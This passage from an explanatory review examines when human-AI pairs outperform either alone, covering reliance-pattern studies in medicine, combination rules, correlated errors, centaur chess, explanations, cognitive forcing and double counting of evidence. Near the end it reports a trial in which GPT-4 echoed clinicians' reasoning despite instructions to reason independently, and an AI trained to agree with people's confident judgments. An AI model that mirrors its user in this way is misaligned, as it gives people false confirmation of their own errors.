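Synergy is harder to reach when one member of the pair is more accurate than the other. Suppose the system is right on 90 of 100 applications and the officer on 70, with independent errors. They disagree on 34, and the officer is right on only 7 of those. Always following the system would get 90 right, and each override adds or removes one correct decision, so overrides help only if more than half of them are correct. An officer who overrode the system on ten of the 34 disagreements at random would be right about twice and wrong about eight times, lowering the score from 90 to about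 84. To beat 90, the officer has to distinguish fairly well between the 7 cases where an override is correct and the 27 where it is wrong.

Correlated errors can remove even those 7 cases. At a correlation of about 0.51, the officer is wrong on every application the system gets wrong, so no way of settling disagreements can raise the pair above 90.

### Counting who was right and who gave way

To apply this arithmetic to real decisions, researchers need to know what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses data from seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Each of the three answers could be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations, or reliance patterns. The table shows how often each pattern occurred in two of the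 studies. In one, 12 radiologists read knee MRI scans with a simulated AI. In the other, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions from video clips with a real AI system.

| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Final decision | What the person did | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Kept a shared error | 82 | 1,126 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Left a shared error | 1 | 245 |
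| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Overrode the AI, mistakenly | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Switched to the AI, correctly | 46 | 827 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Switched to the AI, mistakenly | 21 | 540 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Overrode the AI, correctly | 202 | 954 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Left a shared right answer | 11 | 173 |
| Right | Right | Right | Kept a shared right answer | 947 | 6,464 |

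Campagner and colleagues define two conditions for a person deciding with an AI. Human correction holds when the person is right more often than wrong in overriding the AI, and algorithmic correction holds when the person is right more often than wrong in switching to the AI's answer. They prove that if the final decision always follows an answer on which both agree, the pair achieves synergy, meaning it is more accurate than either alone, exactly when both conditions hold.

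If agreed answers always stand, the pair's decisions differ from the AI's only where the person overrode it, so the pair is more accurate than the AI exactly when most overrides are correct. Likewise, the pair's decisions differ from the person's first answers only where the person switched, so the pair is more accurate than the person exactly when most switches are correct.

In the knee MRI study, the radiologists overrode the AI correctly 202 times and mistakenly 238 times, so their overrides were wrong more often than right. With the AI's help they scored 77 percent, above the 76 percent for their first answers but below the AI's 80 percent. The endoscopists overrode their AI correctly 954 times and mistakenly 251 times, and when they changed their answers, they were also mostly correct. Their final score was 80 percent, higher than both the 77 percent for their first answers and the AI's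 73 percent.

In both studies, people sometimes abandoned an answer on which they and the AI had agreed, so the simple theorem does not strictly apply. Campagner and colleagues give an exact test for such data. It uses a threshold equal to the number of times people abandoned a shared correct answer minus the number of times they abandoned a shared error. Correct overrides minus mistaken overrides must exceed this threshold, and so must correct switches minus mistaken switches. For the MRI study, the threshold is 11 − 1 = 10. The difference for switches is 25, which passes, but the difference for overrides is −36, which fails. For colorectal endoscopy, the threshold is −72 and the differences are 703 and 287, so both pass.

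The next table covers all seven studies.

| Study | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Overrides: correct / mistaken | Switches: correct / mistaken | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 | No |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 | No |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 | Yes |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 | No |
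| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 | No |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 | Yes |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 | Yes |

Synergy occurred in the three studies where the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI, which fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding on relative skill. The sizes of these gains may not carry over to hospitals, because the largest, in spinal X-rays, is based on only 12 images, and the AI was simulated in five of the seven studies.

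Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts fit this explanation poorly. The radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of their 507 disagreements with the AI (87 percent), and clinicians in the other three failures did so in 68 to 74 percent of disagreements. They overrode the AI often, but more than half of the time they were wrong to do so.

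Synergy also differs from what researchers call appropriate reliance, which here means that people accept correct advice more often than they reject it, and reject wrong advice more often than they accept it. In the ulcerative colitis study, clinicians whose first answer was wrong rejected correct advice 345 times and accepted it only 174 times, but the pair still beat both members because correct overrides outnumbered mistaken ones. People can also rely on advice appropriately without achieving synergy. If the officer who is right on 70 applications works with the system that is right on 90, accepts 18 of the 27 pieces of correct advice and rejects 5 of the 7 pieces of wrong advice, both habits are appropriate. But the pair gets 63 + 18 + 5 = 86 right, fewer than the system alone, because the 9 mistaken overrides outnumber the 5 correct ones.

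These conditions are nearly true by definition, since saying that correct overrides must outnumber mistaken ones is almost the same as saying that the pair must be more accurate than the AI. They still help a hospital or a bank see whether it is losing accuracy through overrides or through switches. But they do not show how a person, or a program that combines the two answers, could tell a good override from a bad one.

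### What a rule for combining judgments has to know

The simplest rule gives each judge a fixed weight. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove that no fixed weight can produce synergy in their model. They divide cases into groups, and the person and the algorithm each have an average error in each group. The pair's error in a group is a weighted average of these two errors, and the weight may differ between groups.

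In an example of the model, a doctor and an algorithm each grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.50. The patients are split evenly between two groups, and in both scenarios the pair weights the doctor's grade at 0.25 in group 1 and 0.75 in group 2.

| | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Pair's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A, group 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
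| Scenario A, group 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Scenario A, average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Scenario B, group 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Scenario B, group 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Scenario B, average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The pair leans towards the better judge in both scenarios but achieves synergy only in B, where the doctor and the algorithm differ more from group to group. Donahue and colleagues derive the exact condition. Let H and A be the average errors of the person and the algorithm, with the algorithm better overall, and let w be the weight on the person. The pair achieves synergy if and only if

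(H − A) × average of w < Cov(w, algorithm's error − person's error)

The left side is the loss from giving any weight to the judge who is worse overall, which is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 in both scenarios. The covariance on the right measures how much the weight on the person rises where the algorithm does relatively badly. It is 0.100 in scenario A and 0.175 in scenario B. A fixed weight has zero covariance, so the condition fails. Synergy is also impossible if one judge is at least as good as the other in every group.

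In the same model, whenever a pair achieves synergy, at least one group of cases does no better than with the person alone, and usually does worse. In scenario B, the error for patients in group 2 rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the pair. This can make decisions less fair. If a bank's applicants fell into such groups by age or ethnicity, its average accuracy could improve while one group received worse decisions than before.

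These results assume that the pair's error in each group lies between its members' errors. Numerical estimates can violate this assumption. If the officer puts an applicant's income at $50,000, the system puts it at $70,000 and the true figure is $60,000, the average is right although each judge was off by $10,000. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) shows more generally that averaging can beat both judges when the penalty is the squared error. Ferrario also proves that a pair that can only choose between its members' answers cannot achieve complementarity, but the benchmark in that proof is whichever judge is better on each case, which is much stricter than the usual test for synergy.

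A pair could instead follow whichever judge is more confident in each case. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows why this can backfire even when both judges' stated confidence is calibrated. A judge is calibrated if, for example, 90 percent of the applicants given a 90 percent chance of repaying do repay. In the following made-up figures for the loan office, both the officer and the system are calibrated.

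| Officer's estimate of repayment | System's estimate of repayment | Applications | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 45 | 45 |
| 90% | 40% | 5 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 5 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 45 | 20 |

The officer and the system each get 75 of these 100 applications right if they approve everyone they think has more than a 50 percent chance of repaying. On the ten applications where they disagree, the judge who favours lending is more confident, since 90 percent is further from 50 percent than 40 percent is. A bank that follows the more confident judge makes all ten loans, and none is repaid. It gets 70 applications right, fewer than either judge alone. Averaging the two estimates gives 65 percent on each disagreement, so the bank makes the same ten mistakes.

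The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the judges' probabilities into a yes or a no. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the worse judge, whatever the cases are like. They prove that every reliable rule essentially follows the same judge all the time. The one useful exception is when the other judge is completely certain, not just 95 percent confident. A calibrated judge who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is always right, so following that judge is safe. The only form of teamwork with this guarantee is therefore for one member to make the decisions and the other to correct only the errors it is certain about.

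Synergy is still possible under the theorem, which rules out only a guarantee of it. Campagner and colleagues overstate the theorem when they cite it as showing that synergy is generally impossible for rules that use only the judges' accuracies. In the example above, a bank that refused every application on which the judges disagreed would get 80 right and beat both judges. But the bank could learn to use this rule only from a record of how past disagreements turned out, and the rule might fail on other applicants. Peng and colleagues conclude that successful methods rely either on independent errors or on data about how the two judges' predictions relate to each other and to the outcomes. Learned deferral uses such data. The theorem also applies only to yes-or-no answers scored by accuracy.

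### Estimating the correlation between people and machines

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built a program that learns from data how to combine human and AI classifications. They collected 28,997 classifications from 145 participants, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and bicycle, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified the same images. Participants never saw the networks' answers, so only the program combined the judgments.

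The program assumes that each judge forms a hidden score for every category and that the score for the true category tends to be higher. It also assumes that two judges' scores are correlated, because an image that is hard for one may be hard for the other. It uses images with known answers to estimate how informative each judge's scores are, how each judge expresses confidence and how strong the correlation is. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable category for each new image.

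A simplified version of the model shows what the correlation does. Let h and m be the strength of the person's and the machine's signals, meaning how far the score for the true category stands out from the noise. Let ρ be the correlation between their hidden scores, which is related to the error correlation but is not the same number. The strength of the combined signal is

r = √((h² + m² − 2ρhm) ÷ (1 − ρ²))

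Steyvers and colleagues found correlations of about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. With these correlations, if every judge has a signal of strength 1, adding a second person to the first raises the combined strength to 1.08, and adding a network instead raises it to 1.20.

The formula also implies that r is never smaller than the strength of the stronger signal, so a combiner that knows the strengths and the correlation can always match the better judge and almost always beat it. The average loss that Vaccaro and colleagues found therefore does not show that the weaker judge had nothing to add. The people making the final decision may not have known when to rely on the weaker judge.

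Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that a person and a machine together beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines, which is different from synergy. This comparison matters to a bank choosing between hiring a second officer and buying a scoring system. Across 320 comparisons, the mixed pair did this only when the person and the machine were fairly close in accuracy. Within that range, adding a less accurate machine to a person could help more than adding a second person, and adding a person could still improve on machines that were individually better.

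Confidence ratings helped most when the images were hard. With the least distorted images, the program was right 89.5 percent of the time when it used only the two judges' answers, and 93.3 percent when it also used their confidence ratings and a model of which categories each tended to confuse. With the most distorted images, the same additions raised accuracy from 63.6 to 74.8 percent.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that above a certain threshold of error correlation, no rule based on the judges' answers and confidence can achieve synergy. Their evidence includes 4,000 human-machine pairs from Steyvers and colleagues' data. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

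Guo and colleagues' correlation threshold is hard to accept because their formula is inconsistent with their text. For two equally accurate judges, the formula gives a² ÷ (1 − a), where a is their accuracy. At 80 percent accuracy the threshold is 3.2, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. Guo and colleagues note that the formula is exact only for judges close to chance, and they use a threshold of 0.8 instead for judges who are 80 percent accurate. Both versions rise with accuracy, which would make synergy easier for better judges. Yet Guo and colleagues also write that higher accuracy makes synergy harder and that nearly perfect judges need almost uncorrelated errors.

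When two judges are equally accurate, settling their disagreements by coin toss matches either judge's score. The pair therefore does better if the more confident judge is right in slightly more than half of the disagreements. This is a reason to doubt that any error-correlation threshold below 1 exists. The finding that pairs with less correlated errors gained more is believable, but a bank should not use the formula to decide whether a pairing can work.

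The possible gain from combining two judgments shrinks as the judges become more accurate. Two judges who are each right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, can gain at most 16 percentage points. If each is right 95 percent of the time, the maximum gain is less than 5 points.

### Human-computer chess

In 1998 the former world champion Garry Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which each player consults a chess program, or engine. In the "freestyle" tournaments of 2005 to 2008, any combination of people and engines could compete as a team, and amateurs skilled with chess software won the first one ahead of grandmasters. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024), these teams, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best people and the best engines. The players reported that they could tell where they were stronger than their engine, even though the engine was better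 overall.

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move and may use engines, so a championship final is a contest between human-computer teams. Draws have become much more common in these finals. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, recorded draws in 75 percent of games in the 25th world championship final and 93 percent in the 30th. ICCF's official tables show that the last-placed player lost eight of 16 games, three of them by default, in the *World Championship 24 Final*, which began in 2009, and three games in the *World Championship 29 Final*, which began in 2015.

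The share of draws in the 32nd final was slightly lower, at 87.5 percent, but one player accounted for 13 of the 17 losses. According to a post in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating*, the 33rd final, apparently still unfinished, had 126 draws and no decisive games.

Edwards (2023), the winner of the 32nd championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* how the human contribution shrank. In one game, the top engine line at the time left White a pawn ahead, but the resulting endgame was a draw because Black could block the pawns. Edwards saw this, chose a different move and won, which was a correct override in the terms used earlier. Such chances became rare after engines based on neural networks arrived. In a game from the 32nd final, Edwards spent 37 moves inducing the opponent to advance one pawn. The next step of the plan would have taken more than 50 moves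 without a capture or a pawn move, which is long enough for a player to claim a draw, and the game was drawn. Edwards won the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

Some players still saw a role for people. ChessBase's report on the 28th championship, *A 30 month tournament*, rejected the idea that players merely carry out their engines' moves. In Chess Journalists of America's *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), Edwards said that people had inspired the new ideas and long-term plans in recent games, with computers checking them, and denied that the best computer had simply won.

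The draws are only indirect evidence against the centaurs, because these finals compare teams with other teams, not with engines playing alone. Perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, so draws would become more common as teams improved, even if people were still contributing. A 2017 freestyle tournament offers a more direct comparison. An engine playing alone finished first and the best centaur came third, but that is a single event.

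Shoresh's simulations suggest that the two kinds of player still have different strengths. Shoresh paired Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, with Maia, a network trained to imitate human moves, and found that the pair could play much better than either alone if something chose well between their moves. A network trained to make that choice did it better than a chess expert. This supports the view that choosing between the two judges is the hard part, although Maia only imitates human players and the chooser was another machine.

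Chess may also be an unusually difficult case for the human partner, because the player and the engine have the same information. A loan officer can telephone an employer and learn something missing from the system's data. The officer may then judge correctly some applications that the system gets wrong, however good the system becomes at analyzing the file.

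## A person weighs advice from an AI

A loan officer who has phoned an applicant's employer may know something the AI system does not. Whether that knowledge improves the decision depends on how the officer combines it with the system's advice. The officer may form a view of the file before seeing the recommendation, or may see the recommendation first. The advice could be a bare "refuse", a 40 percent chance of repayment or a paragraph of reasons, and the officer judges how far to trust it on this application. The officer then keeps their own view, adopts the system's answer or settles between the two.

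Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong. It can happen because the officer never formed a view to compare with the recommendation, or because the officer trusts the system's general reputation instead of looking for signs that it is wrong this time. Under-reliance means rejecting the AI when it is right. It can happen because the officer is attached to a first view or remembers an earlier mistake by the system. Researchers call a general tendency towards over-reliance automation bias. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm is more accurate than the person, often after seeing it make a mistake.

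A single decision can't show whether a person tends to over-rely or under-rely on an AI. If the system is right on 90 of 100 applications and an officer can't tell which ten it gets wrong, an officer who wants to be right as often as possible should follow it every time. The officer will then follow wrong advice ten times, and each of these counts as over-reliance. A remedy for over-reliance therefore has to prevent more of these errors than it causes by leading the officer to reject correct advice.

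### Explanations and displayed confidence

Designers add explanations to advice in the hope that people will notice when the AI's reasoning is faulty. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) argued that earlier experiments had tested this poorly because the AI was much more accurate than the participants, who could improve just by following it more often. Bansal and colleagues instead chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person.

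The researchers recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews in the same way, and answering logic questions like those used in American law school admissions. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. Some participants saw its recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, and for logic questions it was a short written argument. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Those judging reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90 percent, which they could not do by copying the AI.

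On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89 percent. Pairs achieved synergy on this task and the other two. Adding an explanation made no detectable difference to overall accuracy on any task. Explanations of the AI's chosen answer raised accuracy when the AI was right, but lowered it on the beer reviews and logic questions when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, they helped even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were obvious to most people, who may have learned to discount its advice.

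They also tried showing the argument for the second-best answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. This made people agree with the AI less often when it was unsure, but did not detectably raise their accuracy, even when a person had written the explanations. It did change participants' opinions of the system. On the beer reviews, 70 percent of those who saw the human-written version found the AI useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence.

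The experiment does not show how much the displayed confidence contributed to the gain, because nobody saw the recommendation without it. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, displayed confidence made no detectable difference to synergy.

Explanations also did little to protect clinicians from a faulty system. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians who received systematically biased predictions were right 61.7 percent of the time, and 63.9 percent when the predictions came with explanations. That difference could be due to chance.

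### Making people think before they see the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people seldom analyse individual recommendations and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which improves with the mere presence of an explanation. They tested cognitive forcing as a remedy. It interrupts a quick judgment so that the person has to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and deliberate pauses.

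In the experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. The three forcing designs made participants answer before seeing the advice, made them wait 30 seconds for it, or showed it only if they asked. The table gives the share of meals for which participants identified the right ingredient.

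| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but on meals where the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse than people with no AI. Forcing did not improve overall accuracy, apparently because participants rejected more of the good advice as well as more of the bad. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. On the rest, the table's figures imply that participants were right about 72 percent of the time when they saw advice at once, and about 67 percent with forcing.

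How these effects balance depends on how often the AI errs. If both effects stayed the same size and the AI were wrong on one meal in ten, forcing would lower overall accuracy by two or three percentage points. This extrapolation is rough, because the implied loss on meals the AI gets right is small and could be due to chance. Still, it suggests that forcing becomes less useful as the AI improves.

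Average trust in the AI was 3.7 out of 5 with forcing and 3.9 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2 to 11 percent at choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement. The others improved from 3 to 6 percent, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient.

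### Counting the same evidence twice

Professional experience does not prevent these errors. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists worked with or without an AI's estimated probability of each condition, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Some read the same X-ray under every combination, with at least two weeks between readings. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored each reading against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

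The AI used only the X-ray but was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, the average distance between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 percent, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The advice improved accuracy when the AI predicted with confidence that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI's prediction was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent.

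To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist combines the two sources:

log-odds of the final estimate = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds of the radiologist's own estimate

The odds are the chance that the condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. Someone who combined the sources correctly would have b and d equal to 1, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own view. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect and compare it to algorithm aversion.

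A radiologist whose only error was giving the AI too little weight would move in the right direction but not far enough, and would still gain from the advice, so this error does not explain the harm. In the best-fitting model, radiologists also treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both come from the same X-ray. When the two estimates tend to be wrong together, this is called correlation neglect, and it means counting shared evidence twice.

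A loan application shows how this can push an estimate the wrong way. Suppose half of applicants repay, so the starting odds of repayment are 1 to 1, and the bank lends only when the chance of repayment is above 85 percent. A good pay slip is four times as common among applicants who repay as among those who don't. The loan officer has seen only the applicant's good pay slip. The AI system has seen the same pay slip and a record of late payments, which is half as common among applicants who repay as among those who don't. Suppose also that, within each of these two groups, having one document doesn't change the chance of having the other. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of repayment are then the starting odds multiplied by the ratio for each piece of evidence.

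| | Odds of repayment | Chance of repayment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 4 to 1 | 80% | Refuse |
| AI alone | 4 × ½ = 2 to 1 | 67% | Refuse |
| Both, counting the pay slip once | 4 × ½ = 2 to 1 | 67% | Refuse |
| Both, counting the pay slip twice | 4 × 2 = 8 to 1 | 89% | Lend |

The late payments are the only new information the system provides, and they should lower the officer's estimate from 80 to 67 percent. An officer who treats the system's 67 percent as separate evidence in the applicant's favor instead raises the estimate to 89 percent and makes a loan that either estimate alone would have ruled out.

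The radiologists' results fit this account. The AI's advice increased their average error by 0.042, on a scale from 0 to 1, in cases where double counting would move an estimate in the wrong direction. The advice reduced their error by 0.095 in cases where double counting would move the estimate in the right direction without overshooting. A model in which radiologists give the AI too little weight but do not double count predicted an improvement in both kinds of case. Agarwal and colleagues did not register this analysis in advance, so other explanations should be taken more seriously than they would be after a planned test. The radiologists had studied the AI's track record and 50 example cases before they began, so a short briefing was evidently not enough to prevent the errors.

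### When distrust protects a person

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general condition. Advice makes a person less accurate when the accuracy lost by misusing it exceeds the accuracy gained from its new information. A later paper by the same six researchers, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), shows how the result depends on how much the person's evidence overlaps with the AI's and how much the person trusts the AI.

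Suppose the officer has ten equally informative pieces of evidence and the system has five, four of which the officer already has, so together they have eleven different pieces. An officer who treats all five as new counts four pieces twice and, by Kong and colleagues' formula, is only as accurate as someone with 9.8 pieces, slightly worse than with no advice. An officer who gives the system's evidence half weight is as accurate as someone with 10.2 pieces, slightly better than with no advice. Giving the advice less weight reduces the harm from double counting but does not eliminate it. In the pay slip example, an officer who gave the system a quarter of its full weight would reach 83 percent and still refuse the loan.

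Trusting an AI more can make people less accurate if they double-count evidence that both they and the AI have used. This complicates the usual advice to teach people to trust an AI as much as its accuracy warrants.

Kong and colleagues tested their model on data from ChatBench, an experiment where online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with help from a language model. Across 2,199 answers, accuracy rose from 61 percent to 82 percent. The workers gave the AI about 0.29 of the weight that a perfect combiner would, close to the figure for the radiologists. But the workers were held to a stricter standard, because the perfect combiner is given how often the AI answered each question correctly over as many as 50 attempts. The workers never saw this information, whereas the radiologists had the AI's probability on the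 screen.

The data ruled out complete correlation neglect but could not show how much neglect remained. Only about 7 percent of the AI's evidence overlapped with the person's for GPT-4o, and 13 percent for the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, so double counting could do little harm. Double counting is a greater danger in radiology or lending, where the person and the AI often read the same image or file.

Workers paired with GPT-4o were right 85 percent of the time, less than the 88 percent that GPT-4o scored alone. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92 percent of disagreements, while the workers followed it in 70 percent. The rule was right 88 percent of the time. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the workers. The workers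 had an advantage over the rule because they could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning.

### Doctors advised by language models

Access to a language model did not clearly improve doctors' diagnoses in a 2024 trial, although the model gives reasons that doctors can question, which might be expected to help them recognise good advice. In the trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with their usual reference sources, or with those sources and GPT-4. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a median score of 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The model did not clearly save time either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives averages of 519 seconds per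 case with it and 565 without, a difference that could also be due to chance.

Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians had written poor prompts, held on to their first diagnoses or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial did not test any of these explanations.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to improve the exchange between clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed, with comments. Clinicians averaged 85 percent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 percent when they gave their own first, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups scored higher than clinicians using ordinary resources (75 percent) and lower than the AI alone (90 percent). The trial therefore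 offers no evidence that forming a view first makes doctors more accurate.

When the clinician went first, the AI unexpectedly tended to repeat the clinician's thinking, despite instructions to reason independently. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that in a check of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses matched the AI's 48 percent of the time when the clinician had gone first, but 3 percent when the AI had. A doctor who takes such a match as independent confirmation is counting their own evidence twice. Keeping the doctor's diagnosis from the AI until it has answered would avoid the problem.

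In Goh and colleagues' trial, access to the model closed about 2 points of a 16-point gap between physicians and the AI. In Everett and colleagues' trial, assistance closed 7 to 10 points of a 15-point gap. The redesigned exchange may explain the larger improvement in Everett and colleagues' trial, but the trials also differed in participants and scoring, so comparing them does not show whether it did.

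Both trials used GPT-4, and newer systems are much stronger. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 percent of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. No physicians in the study used the AI, so the study does not show how well they would have done with its advice.

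With a gap that large, a physician would have to be very selective about overriding the AI. If their errors were independent, the physician would be right and the AI wrong on about 6 of every 100 such cases, and the reverse would be true of about 53. That assumption favours the physician, because difficult cases tend to mislead both. Real patients could still give a physician information that the AI lacks, as clinical history did for the radiologists.

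### Withholding advice or adapting it to the person

Explanations changed how often people accepted advice, and cognitive forcing helped when the advice was wrong, but neither made people more accurate overall than simpler advice did. Another approach is to change which advice people receive.

One option is to withhold the AI's advice in some cases. Because uncertain predictions made the radiologists less accurate, Agarwal and colleagues used their experimental data to calculate who should decide each case. The best choice was usually the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and seldom the radiologist with the AI's advice. They also found that many more patients would benefit from assisted decisions if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the experiment, and the physician Eric Topol have since argued for separating the roles of radiologists and AI,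 according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. Kong and colleagues' model implies withholding the AI's advice when the AI is weak and its evidence largely repeats the person's, showing the advice when the AI is somewhat stronger, and letting the AI decide alone when it is stronger still. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) cites a model by Dai and Singh in which doctors sometimes do best without AI advice for medium-risk patients, whose diagnoses are the most uncertain.

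These results are calculations, and withholding recommendations may work differently in practice. An officer who usually sees a recommendation may take a missing one to mean that the system was unsure, and then treat the file with more suspicion than it deserves. A live trial would have to check for this.

The other option is to switch between agreeing with people and correcting them. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue that an AI adds most where people are weak, but that if it contradicts them where they feel confident, they may stop trusting it and ignore it when they need it. In their model, a confident person always keeps their first answer. An unsure person follows the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with that person when they are confident. If the AI agreed with an officer in 90 percent of the cases where the officer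 was confident, the officer would follow it 90 percent of the time when unsure.

Amin, Yin and Khanna trained one AI to copy people's judgments where people were confident and another to be accurate where people were unsure. For each case, their system shows the advice of whichever AI is more confident. They tested it on photographs of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse. Without advice, people were right 65 percent of the time.

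| AI giving the advice | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree with people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to complement people | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained for the pair's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between agreeing and complementing | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The switching system produced the most accurate pair, but it would have been more accurate without the person. The gain was also simulated. The researchers estimated people's errors and confidence from 4,644 real answers, then used their own model to determine when a person would follow the advice. They assumed that people trust an AI more when it agrees with them, so the test could not confirm this.

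The agreeing AI learns to copy people's confident mistakes along with their correct answers. This does no harm in the simulation, which assumes that a confident person ignores the advice. But a real loan officer might read the AI's agreement as a second opinion and become even surer of a wrong decision, although an AI trained to copy the officer's judgment has added no evidence.

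## An AI decides which cases go to a person

Under deferral, a person sees only the cases that the AI system passes on. Online platforms moderate content this way. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes how an algorithm filters out content that is easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest. Deferral improves decisions only if the rule for passing on cases can identify, before anyone knows the answer, those that the person is more likely than the system to get right.

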